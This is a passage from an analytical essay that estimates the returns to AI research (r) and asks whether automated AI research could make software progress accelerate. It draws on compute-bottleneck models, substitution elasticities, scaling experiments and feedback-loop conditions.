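| Staff and compute share the credit, and both keep growing | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute share the credit, and only staff keep growing | 0.96 × 1/3 | 0.32 |

Correcting the credit for past progress lowers r from 1.29 to 0.96. It falls further, to 0.32, only if compute stops growing. Each doubling of staff would then add a third of a doubling to research input.

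All of the inputs are uncertain. The rate of 1.3 is for spending, and chips also became cheaper per operation, so compute probably grew faster than that, which would make r lower. On the other hand, Ho and Whitfill mention that OpenAI "more than doubled" its compute in the latest year and that AI companies nearly double their staff each year, which could fit slower growth than the calculation uses. If compute and staff had each exactly doubled every year, r would be 1.59 for all inputs and 0.53 for labour alone (own calculation).

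The calculation also leaves out research done elsewhere, such as the academic work that OpenAI builds on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

The two-thirds weight on compute comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024, the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, including their equity, and using a broader definition of research spending raises compute's share to about 75%. As the share rises from 59% to 75%, r for labour alone falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

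Shares of spending are a good measure of how much chips and staff each contribute to progress only if the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress. One commenter in an online discussion of compute bottlenecks doubted that it does. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold, even though Anthropic spends more on chips. With weights based on those guesses, r for labour alone would be about 0.8.

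The definition of software matters even more. Ho and Whitfill's rate of 1.1 covers only training efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden assume that software, broadly defined, improves 16-fold a year, a continuous rate of 2.8. They also give compute a weight of only one-half. The next table shows r for labour alone under each combination, keeping OpenAI's growth rates for staff and compute.

| Growth of software | Compute has two-thirds of the weight | Compute has half |
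|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year (training efficiency) | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 16-fold a year (broad sense) | 0.80 | 1.29 |

Only one combination gives an r above one. The 16-fold rate depends on a judgement about the value of more capable models, so that judgement largely determines whether r for labour alone could exceed one today.

Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving compute out of their model. They define r as the return to extra labour when compute stays roughly constant, but they take its value from Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which don't hold compute constant. With an average lambda of 1.40 and beta of 1.01, they calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r stays at this level and no other bottleneck appears.

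Ho and Whitfill think all their estimates should be cut to a third when compute is fixed, which puts every central estimate below one. By our arithmetic, the same cut to the average lambda would make each doubling of software take about 46% longer than the last, instead of 24% less time. Even giving labour half the weight, which would only halve lambda, would make each doubling take about 24% longer. The forecast of a year and a half therefore assumes that compute for experiments hardly matters. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on how much it matters mixed.

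### Davidson and Houlden's two deductions

Davidson and Houlden lower r once for each kind of help, from 4 to 3 for the experiments and from 3 to 1.7 for the new scales.

The first cut, of a quarter, looks small. If labour and compute have equal weight, it is right only if compute for experiments grew a third as fast as research labour. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 1.5 times as fast as its staff. At that ratio, the same formula gives a cut of 60%, which lowers r from 4 to 1.6. But Davidson and Houlden started from research on image recognition in an earlier period, when compute and labour may have grown at quite different rates.

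For the second cut, they multiplied r by the ratio of Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time to OpenAI's 16 months:

3 × 9/16 ≈ 1.7

The idea behind it is reasonable. OpenAI tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, so its measurements include only gains that were available without ever larger training runs. Epoch AI's faster rate also includes gains that came with scale. If scale explains the difference between the two rates, their ratio shows how much of the progress would have happened without larger training runs.

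However, different teams made the two measurements with different methods, so scale may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's measurements also don't match the scenario, because the training runs it compared got smaller as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep its training runs the same size. If some methods work better at larger scale, OpenAI's rate understates progress at a constant scale, and the cut from 3 to 1.7 is too large. A better test would hold training compute fixed and measure how much performance improves.

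### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of scale directly by retraining language models. They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) or the method for representing word order, and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

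Together, the improvements made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the combination delivered about a third fewer doublings of efficiency than expected. This weakens the argument that we can add up the values of r for separate parts of software because their gains multiply.

These small-scale gains fell far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that an earlier study, based on published results from many models, had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Even after adding estimates from the literature for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

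They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for transformers and 20 million for LSTMs. For both, the avoidable part of the model's prediction error fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. We calculate from these exponents that every tenfold increase in compute widens the transformer's lead in compute efficiency about 2.4-fold. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so those improvements helped about as much at every scale.

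Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain when they extend the trends to 10^22 operations, roughly the scale of 2023. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold.

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352 times | Yes |
| Balancing model size and data better (the Chinchilla result) | 3.7 times | Yes |
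| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | No |

The gain from the Chinchilla result grows with scale because developers had been following an earlier rule that put too much of any extra compute into larger models and too little into more data. The more compute they had, the more they lost by following it.

The total is very uncertain. All the experiments ran on eight chips over three days, and the 2023 scale is tens of thousands of times larger than their biggest runs. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still matched the experiments at 10^16 operations. But the two scale-dependent changes explain most of the progress in every case.

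If measured progress depends on scale, software can appear to improve without any new ideas. A series of ever larger transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer of the same size stays constant. When forecasters divide the scale-dependent growth by the growth in the number of researchers, they credit the researchers with gains that came from buying more chips.

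However, scale-dependent gains don't disappear when compute stops growing. If developers had had 2023's compute in 2017, switching to transformers would have given them the full gain at once. A compute freeze would only stop the transformer's lead over the LSTM from widening. Training compute grew about 4.1-fold a year, which would have widened that lead about 27-fold between 2017 and 2023 without any further invention. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 40% of the 3,360-fold total (arithmetic).

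The next table shows what Davidson and Houlden's r of 3 becomes under different ways of counting. The first row is their estimate, and the others are illustrations based on the results for language models.

| Gains that still count when scale stops growing | Share of all gains, on a logarithmic scale | r, starting from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two doubling times for image recognition | 56% | 1.7 |
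| Everything except the widening of the transformer's lead after 2017 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Only gains available at 10^16 operations (about 20-fold in a decade) | 37% | 1.1 |
| Only gains that are the same at every scale | 12% | 0.35 |

The last row is too pessimistic because it doesn't count researchers' invention of the transformer. In the third row, compute stops growing at a very small scale. The second row is closest to a freeze in compute at the frontier, and it agrees with Davidson and Houlden's second deduction. That deduction may therefore be about the right size, even though the ratio behind it compares the wrong things.

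But most of the gain that remains in the second row came from a single invention, the transformer. If another method as good as the transformer works at today's scale, r could stay high for some time after a freeze. If the next one needs training runs 1,000 times larger, researchers might not find it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could perform worse than its rivals in small models and better in large ones, so a shortage of compute can prevent researchers from recognising a good idea as well as from using it.

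### If researchers can't replace experiments

So far, each doubling of labour has had the same effect on research input, however many researchers share the chips. This may be too generous, because a thousand researchers waiting for one computer wouldn't get much done. Economists describe such limits with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

research input = (w × compute^rho + (1 − w) × labour^rho)^(1/rho)

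Here w is the weight of compute, and rho measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. As rho approaches zero, the formula becomes the one used above, where each doubling of labour always helps by the same factor. If rho is positive, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. If rho is negative, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. The corresponding elasticity of substitution is sigma = 1/(1 − rho). (Tadepalli's sigma is for substitution between research tasks instead.)

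Suppose compute, labour and research input all start at 1, and labour then grows without limit while compute stays at 1. If rho is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero and research input approaches w^(1/rho), where w is the weight on compute. With equal weights and a rho of −0.4, this ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. If lambda is one, unlimited labour could therefore make progress at most about 5.7 times as fast. With a lambda of 0.6, the maximum would be only 2.8 times. With a rho of −0.2 and a lambda of one, it would be 32 times.

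A rho of −0.4 would rule out the eightfold speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expect from automation, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need. Researchers at Epoch AI first raised this objection informally, and it is probably the strongest reason to doubt that software progress could keep accelerating on its own.

If labour and compute are complements, r for cognitive labour also falls as the number of researchers grows, even if lambda and beta don't change. In the next table, r for all inputs is 3, the weights are equal and rho is −0.4.

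| Labour, relative to the start | Research input | r for cognitive labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 0.18 |

It falls below one when labour has grown 5.7-fold. If rho were zero, it would stay at 1.5 in every row.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how the conditions for explosive growth on fixed compute depend on sigma. If sigma is above one, r for all inputs only has to exceed one. If sigma is exactly one, r for all inputs multiplied by labour's weight must exceed one. If sigma is below one, beta would have to be negative, meaning that improvements would get easier to find as software got better. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

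They also tried to estimate sigma from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If the laboratories responded by using a lot more compute per researcher, they were presumably able to substitute compute for researchers. This approach gives a sigma of 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are easy to substitute.

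But the laboratories' models were also growing. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best current model, each useful experiment cost more even as the price of compute fell. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, and got a sigma of −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

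The first estimate implies that compute hardly limits researchers, and the second implies that it limits them completely. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of the training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed drastically.

The data behind the second estimate are worse, though. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the labs, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though it is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit to the data isn't very informative.

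A commenter also pointed out that this method puts the cost of OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, while the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error like this wouldn't bias sigma if it were the same size at every laboratory and in every year, but nobody has checked whether it is. With only 27 observations from four companies, the data are consistent with both strong substitution and almost none.

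### Could automated researchers manage with fewer chips?

Better software can reduce the compute that experiments need. In an online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper, one reader pointed out that software twice as efficient would let a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers and experiments on the same chips. Both inputs would grow together, so neither would limit the other. The threshold would again apply to r for all inputs, whatever the value of sigma. With OpenAI's figures, the relevant r would be 0.96 instead of 0.32.

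This works only if the compute needed for an experiment falls about as fast as the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Most experiments involve training models, while AI researchers mainly use compute to run already trained models, and the efficiency of training and running models could improve at different rates. If labour and compute are complements, the slower improvement limits how much the faster one helps. The compute needed for small experiments may fall especially slowly, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency at 10^16 operations improved only about 20-fold in a decade.

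If useful experiments have to be near the frontier, the gain may cancel out completely, because a developer that uses better algorithms to train a more powerful frontier model also needs more powerful models in its experiments. It could avoid this by keeping its models' capability constant for a while and using every improvement to reduce the compute they need. That would give it a much larger automated workforce before it tried to build smarter models.

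Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier's compute predicts results at the frontier, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't change the condition for an explosion if the factor stays at 1,000. To change it, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that each experiment needed a smaller and smaller share of the frontier's compute.

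Using tiny models, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper improvement by measuring how performance changed with scale. The transformer is often cited as a warning against relying on small experiments, because its advantage is much smaller at low compute. The researchers already knew which design would win, and their estimate of its lead at large scale was very imprecise. But a laboratory might not need much precision if it only wanted to know which ideas deserved a larger test.

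Finally, automated researchers could choose and design their experiments better, or find improvements that need no experiments. Historical data aren't much help here, because laboratories could hire more people but not people who think 30 times as fast. Even if extra human researchers were a poor replacement for compute, much better researchers might be a good one. We can't distinguish these cases using Whitfill and Wu's model, since it treats all labour as the same.

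### What a slowdown before AGI would do to r

We can use OpenAI's figures to see what would happen if compute growth slowed while staff kept growing at the same rate. For the next table, we assume that labour and compute are neither complements nor substitutes (sigma is one) and that lambda and beta stay constant.

| Growth of compute | Growth of software | Software growth divided by staff growth | r for all inputs |
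|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| 1.9-fold a year | 2-fold a year | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| None | 1.3-fold a year | 0.32 | 0.96 |

If compute growth halved, r for all inputs would not change, and r for labour alone would stay at 0.32. An estimate of r based only on software and staff would fall from 1.29 to 0.81, but the fall would only reflect how much of the earlier progress came from compute.

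A slowdown could also lower r. If labour and compute are complements, r for cognitive labour falls whenever labour grows faster than compute. That could begin well before AGI, because AI systems that do part of the research add labour without adding chips for experiments. Researchers would also lose the chance to test methods at new scales, but this would probably lower r more gradually, as they ran out of untried methods at the existing scale. And if software had to supply more of the progress needed for AGI, it would be closer to its limits when AGI arrived.

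The revealed part of the drop would probably come first, since it needs no change in how hard software is to improve. With OpenAI's figures, this part alone would put r for cognitive labour well below one. How much further r would fall depends mostly on rho, for which there is no reliable estimate.

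## What could keep r above one?

r could rise, or at least fall more slowly, because better software makes AI researchers more skilled as well as cheaper to run, and because developers may keep finding new kinds of improvement as the old ones run out. Even if r falls, AI progress could keep speeding up for a while, because AI is taking over more of the research and bringing in money for more chips.

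### More capable researchers

Davidson and Houlden double their estimate of r because developers can use more efficient training to build better models. They base this adjustment on two estimates of how useful the better model is when training efficiency doubles. Small machine-learning experiments suggest it is as useful as 1.7 doublings of the AI workforce, or 3.2 times as many copies. Studies of human productivity suggest 2.5 doublings, or 5.7 times as many copies. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments.

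Without this factor of 2, their r would be 0.85 today instead of 1.7, and about 0.6 at full automation instead of 1.2. If the factor were 1.7, r at full automation would work out to only about 1.02.

Neither kind of evidence is strong enough for so much to depend on it. Davidson and Houlden describe the experiments as "toy" ones, and applying them to AI that can do research means extrapolating a long way. Studies of human productivity compare people with each other, so converting a difference between two people into an amount of training compute requires a further assumption. Neither source measures what we need to know, which is how much more AI research gets done with a better model.

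We can roughly check the factor of 2 with figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected for another purpose. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling training efficiency does the same. Older research on trading training compute against the compute used to run a model implies that each point is worth about 15 to 30% more AI researchers. We calculate that doubling training efficiency would then be worth between 1 and 2 doublings of the workforce. The factor of 2 is at the top of this range, and the bottom would mean no upward adjustment. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the research is out of date, and that the 15 to 30% comes from combining two studies of different tasks and model generations.

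Forethought has a more qualitative argument for counting capability. Most of AI's growing economic importance over the past decade came from new abilities, not from doing old tasks more cheaply. Developers were also much more excited by GPT-4, which was more capable than GPT-3.5, than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly just cheaper. This is a good reason to think capability matters a lot, but we can't tell from it whether the factor is 1.2 or 3. In Tadepalli's model, greater capability also can't make up for efficiency returns below one.

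A constant factor for capability raises r once, so r takes longer to fall to one, but it doesn't slow the decline. The factor would slow the decline only if each doubling of training efficiency were worth more researchers than the last. Cunningham and colleagues find no sign that later doublings add more points, since scores on the index have risen in a nearly straight line with each doubling of training compute. Each extra point might help research more than the one before, but no one has measured this for AI that does all the research. The factor could also shrink. Davidson and Houlden note that developers may have to use a lot of compute to generate good training data, which they didn't need to do in the past.

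### Improvements after initial training

Fine-tuning, better prompts and added tools can improve a model without repeating its initial training. One analysis that Forethought cites found that one such method often helped as much in a particular area as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. Where these gains multiply with those from initial training, they raise r.

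Davidson and Houlden use a factor of 1.45 for these methods. This is consistent with their assumption that training efficiency doubles every six months with them and every eight or nine months without them, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.5. But the six-month figure is also a judgement. Forethought reached the same figure by taking the midpoint of two estimates: about eight months for training alone, and about four months for the cost of running models, which also fell because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

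Newer estimates leave the size of the factor very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of threefold a year for initial training. For all AI software together, they list 3.5-fold a year, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and 10-fold, from Anson Ho's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, the combined rates are 1.14 and 2.1 times the rate for initial training. The next table shows Davidson and Houlden's r with their factor replaced by each of these ratios and everything else unchanged.

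| Factor for improvements after initial training | r today | r at full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 (3.5-fold a year) | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.45 (as published) | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2.1 (10-fold a year) | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Counting the extra output without the extra researchers can also distort the estimate of r. The estimate is unaffected if the staff working on these methods grew at the same rate as everyone else, because r depends only on growth rates. But suppose a laboratory doubled its staff on initial training from 100 to 200, while its staff on later improvements grew from 10 to 200 (invented figures). Total staff then grew 3.6-fold, or nearly two doublings, so dividing all the progress by the growth in initial-training staff would overstate r by a factor of almost two.

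These methods may also help if compute stops growing, because many of them don't need large experiments. Forethought lowers its estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. It expects r to be near 2 if prompting and added tools can improve AI a lot, and near 0.5 if progress depends on large experiments.

Improvements made after initial training probably raise r and keep it higher for as long as they continue at the same rate. They may also slow its decline, but only if developers keep finding new ones.

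### A new stock of improvements or a single jump

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the obvious recent candidate for a new source of progress. A model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early result. The method clearly made AI better at many tasks, but a big improvement by itself doesn't show that r will stay high.

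Suppose r is 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling of cumulative research. During the second doubling, researchers discover a method that improves software eightfold, which is three extra doublings of software. The table compares two possibilities for what happens next (all figures are invented).

| Doubling of cumulative research | Software doublings without the method | With a single jump | With a new stock of improvements |
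|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The last two columns are identical during the discovery. They differ only later, depending on whether further research on the method keeps producing extra gains. Estimating r from the second doubling alone would give 4.1 in both cases.

In the last column, r still falls by 0.1 with each doubling, but from a higher starting point. To stop the decline, researchers would need another discovery like this for every five doublings of cumulative research. If cumulative research doubled 1.24 times a year, as Tadepalli estimates for staff at the leading laboratories, they would need one about every four years. If automated researchers doubled it every month, they would need the next discovery within five months.

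Reinforcement learning may offer more than a single jump. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with filtering the text used for initial training, which they think gives a one-time boost. They say developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments for models to practise in, and that AI systems could help design future ones. If each generation of AI can build better practice problems for the next, the supply might last a long time.

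But they also say that AI systems working on algorithms without human help may quickly run into diminishing returns, a pattern that people have often noticed informally. Cunningham and Shetty turned it into a formal model in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). If that pattern holds for practice environments, AI systems could produce thousands of them and still learn less from each new batch.

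Some of the gain from reasoning also comes from spending more compute on each answer. That can make a model more useful without making its software more efficient, and it means a fixed stock of chips can run fewer copies. Forethought describes an extreme case in which an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's work. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. So we should subtract the extra compute before we count better reasoning as a rise in r.

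A new method can also improve quickly but do little for software as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". In one of their cases, an algorithm is already close to a ceiling. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip gets 50% of the chip's possible performance, research can at most double that.

In another, AI needs two processes, and researchers can improve only one of them. The total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, and the table shows what happens if each starts with half of it.

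| Improvement in the second process | Improvement overall | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

Even if the second process had a very high r of its own, the overall gain would never exceed a factor of two. So the argument that we can add up the values of r for different parts of software works only when their gains multiply. A new method can keep the overall r high only if it improves the parts that currently limit the overall gain.

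Automated researchers might not be good at finding such methods. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could become good at improving algorithms against a benchmark but remain worse at making major breakthroughs, such as systems that learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations. In that case AI would use up the existing stock of improvements faster than it opened up new ones, and r would fall sooner. But they allow that a narrow system could come across a breakthrough while pursuing a benchmark score.

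Forethought raises the most optimistic possibility, that a shortage of compute would push automated researchers towards a new paradigm. They might rely less on experiments, or even design AI systems explicitly instead of training them. A new paradigm could both raise r and move the limits of software further away. Past values of r provide no way to estimate how likely such a shift is. Davidson and Houlden leave it out of their model, along with the opposite possibility, that the current paradigm stops producing improvements soon after automation.

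### Separating r from the strength of the feedback loop

Until AI does all the research, acceleration depends on more than r. Cunningham and colleagues work out the general condition for acceleration using elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

Better software affects the next year's improvement in two ways. It changes how hard further improvements are to find, and this direct effect has an elasticity of 1 − beta. It also makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. The elasticity of this second effect is the product of the elasticities along the way, from efficiency to capability and from capability to new improvements. Progress accelerates without outside help if the two effects add up to more than one:

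(1 − beta) + effect through AI capability > 1

So the effect through AI capability has to exceed beta. If human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all feed into a single measure of research effort, we can rearrange the condition as a product of three factors:

r × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

In the standard model of full automation, the last two factors multiply to one, so the condition is that r exceeds one. While humans still do much of the research, the product is less than one, so r has to be higher.

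Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate each factor. They set r to one because training efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the last factor at 6.5, so a 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress would then be self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

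To estimate the actual figure, they compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

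At 9% per point, r would have to be about 1.7 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Davidson and Houlden put today's r at 1.7, but their figure doesn't meet this condition because it already includes the value of more capable AI, which this calculation counts in the other two factors. Counting that value in both places would make the loop look about twice as strong as it is.

The 9% is very rough and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That figure also describes work that people do, which is only part of the research input. A METR survey found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. If the true gain over the 16 points were twofold, each point would have added only about 4%.

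But 9% is an average, and the condition depends on what the next point will add. If the value of each point rose steadily from zero and the total gain really was fourfold, the latest point would have added about 17%, slightly more than the threshold. If the total gain was twofold, it would have added about 9% (arithmetic). So the loop may recently have become strong enough even though the average is below the threshold, but this is harder to believe because the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated.

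Cunningham and colleagues think the value of each point of capability is probably rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Favaro and Clark's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) compared AI research decisions made by Anthropic's models with those made by human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These figures don't measure how much extra research a point of capability produces, but they all suggest that this amount has increased.

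### Automation can hide a fall in r

The loop can therefore get stronger even as improvements become harder to find. The next table shows the product of the three factors for several hypothetical combinations, with the last factor fixed at 6.5.

| r | Extra research effort per index point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9% | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 15% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.78 |

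Between the first row and the third, r falls by a fifth, but the loop, which was too weak to speed up AI progress, becomes strong enough because AI does more of the research. Someone who saw only the speedup might conclude that r had risen.

Automation can't offset a falling r forever, because eventually there is nothing left to automate. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the extra effort from each point is the 15 to 30% mentioned earlier, multiplied by the share of research input that comes from AI labour. Acceleration would require r to exceed about 0.5 to 1 if AI labour supplied all of the input, or about 1 to 2 if experiments still supplied half (calculated from their formula).

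Automation leaves r unchanged, but it lowers the value of r needed for acceleration until research is fully automated. Once AI labour has reached its largest possible share, any further fall in r weakens the loop. Automation could therefore explain fast progress before AGI even if r were already falling, so such progress would be poor evidence about what happens afterwards.

### Help from chips and the wider economy

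AI progress can also draw on technologies other than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) develop a general theory of technologies that help improve one another, add the effects of economic growth, and apply the result to AI. Cunningham and colleagues build their own model on this theory.

Suppose there are two technologies, software and chips (the figures are invented). Making software 1% better raises the amount it improves each year by 0.8%. That is too little for acceleration, and with lambda at 0.6 it corresponds to an r of 0.75 under full automation. Chips have the same returns. But a 1% improvement in either technology also raises the other's yearly improvement by 0.3%. If both get 1% better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 0.8% + 0.3%, or 1.1%, which is enough for them to accelerate together,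 although neither would alone.

With more than two technologies, the same test uses a matrix of all the elasticities. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is greater than one. So AI progress could accelerate even with r below one for software, if chips, data or economic output respond strongly enough.

In the economic part of the loop, more capable AI produces more output, and some of that output pays for chips and data. Extra training compute makes AI more capable directly, while extra compute for experiments and for running AI researchers improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that adds these effects to the loop through software. The loop through software has a strength of about 0.59. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input and we ignore extra data, we calculate that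 the total reaches one when each point on the index raises output by just under 4%.

For the whole economy, 4% is far beyond anything observed. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8% over the next three.

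For a single AI company, output means revenue, and 4% looks much easier to reach. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. Even if all 16 points of progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken only a year, revenue would have grown about 7% per point. But more capable models are only one cause of rising revenue, and investors fund most of AI companies' spending. The formula also assumes that spending on compute rises in step with output.

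These loops are slower than the software loop because someone has to build the chips and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that productivity may not grow fast enough to keep paying for AI research. They add that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Economic growth and better chips don't make software easier to improve, so r for all inputs stays the same. But they do mean that compute can't be assumed to be fixed. In the extreme case, AI could become more capable at an accelerating rate even if r were zero, provided that each point on the index raised output by more than about 15% and all of that added output went into training compute. Spending on chips would drive that explosion, so it couldn't be predicted from r for software.

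## What evidence would show whether r is falling?

Even a large fall in r would be hard to see in the pace of software progress. Suppose research input grows by 40% a year. On a steady path, software then improves by a factor of 1.4^r a year, which is 1.77 if r is 1.7 and 1.50 if r is 1.2. After three years, software would be only about 1.7 times as good with the higher r as with the lower one. The two published rates for all AI software together, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, differ by a factor of almost three after one year.

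The pace of software progress would also respond slowly to a fall in r. If r dropped overnight from 1.7 to 1.2 because beta rose, and lambda is one, the growth rate of software would take about 19 months to move halfway to its new level (calculated from the law of motion). The difference is easier to see when research grows faster. If research grew 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli gives for staff at the leading laboratories, software would improve 4.4-fold a year at an r of 1.7 and 2.9-fold at 1.2. But both figures lie within the 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 for the estimate Tadepalli weights most heavily.

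Even if software improves at a steady pace, we can't tell whether r is steady without knowing how fast research input grew. The table assumes that software improves threefold every year.

| Growth of research input per year | r |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 |

If labs moved from the first row to the last over several years, r would fall by more than half, but software progress would look the same.

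It is more informative to measure how many times as much research each doubling of software takes as the one before. If lambda is one, that multiple rises only when r falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that three successive doublings take 100, 150 and 225 researcher-years. The multiple is 1.5 both times, so r is constant at about 1.7. If the third doubling takes 270 researcher-years instead, the multiple rises to 1.8 and r falls to about 1.2. Detecting a fall in r therefore requires data on at least three doublings, with research effort measured the same way for each. The public data fall short of this in different ways.

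### Training to GPT-2's level

The 700-fold improvement since 2019 in training a model to GPT-2's level spans nine and a half doublings, which is more than enough for this test. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes the improvement as a fall in training time on fixed hardware.

The detailed records cover only the end of this period and come from the NanoGPT speed run, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold gain. Dividing the total gain by 31 leaves about 23-fold, which must have come mostly between 2019 and 2024, but the total doesn't show how much came in each year.

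The size of the improvement also depends on what counts as progress. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates how many arithmetic operations each record needed, rather than how long it took. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that research input doubled every year.

| What counts as progress, 2019 to 2026 | Total gain | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
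| Less training time on the same hardware | 707 times | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Fewer operations, including better data and better use of it | About 300 times | 2.2 times | 1.1 |
| Fewer operations, with the data held fixed | About 30 times | 1.6 times | 0.7 |

Using the first definition for the early years and the last for the later years would make r appear to have halved, even if nothing had changed. Another figure people cite, a 75-fold fall in cost, covers 2019 to 2024 and partly reflects chips becoming roughly ten times cheaper per operation.

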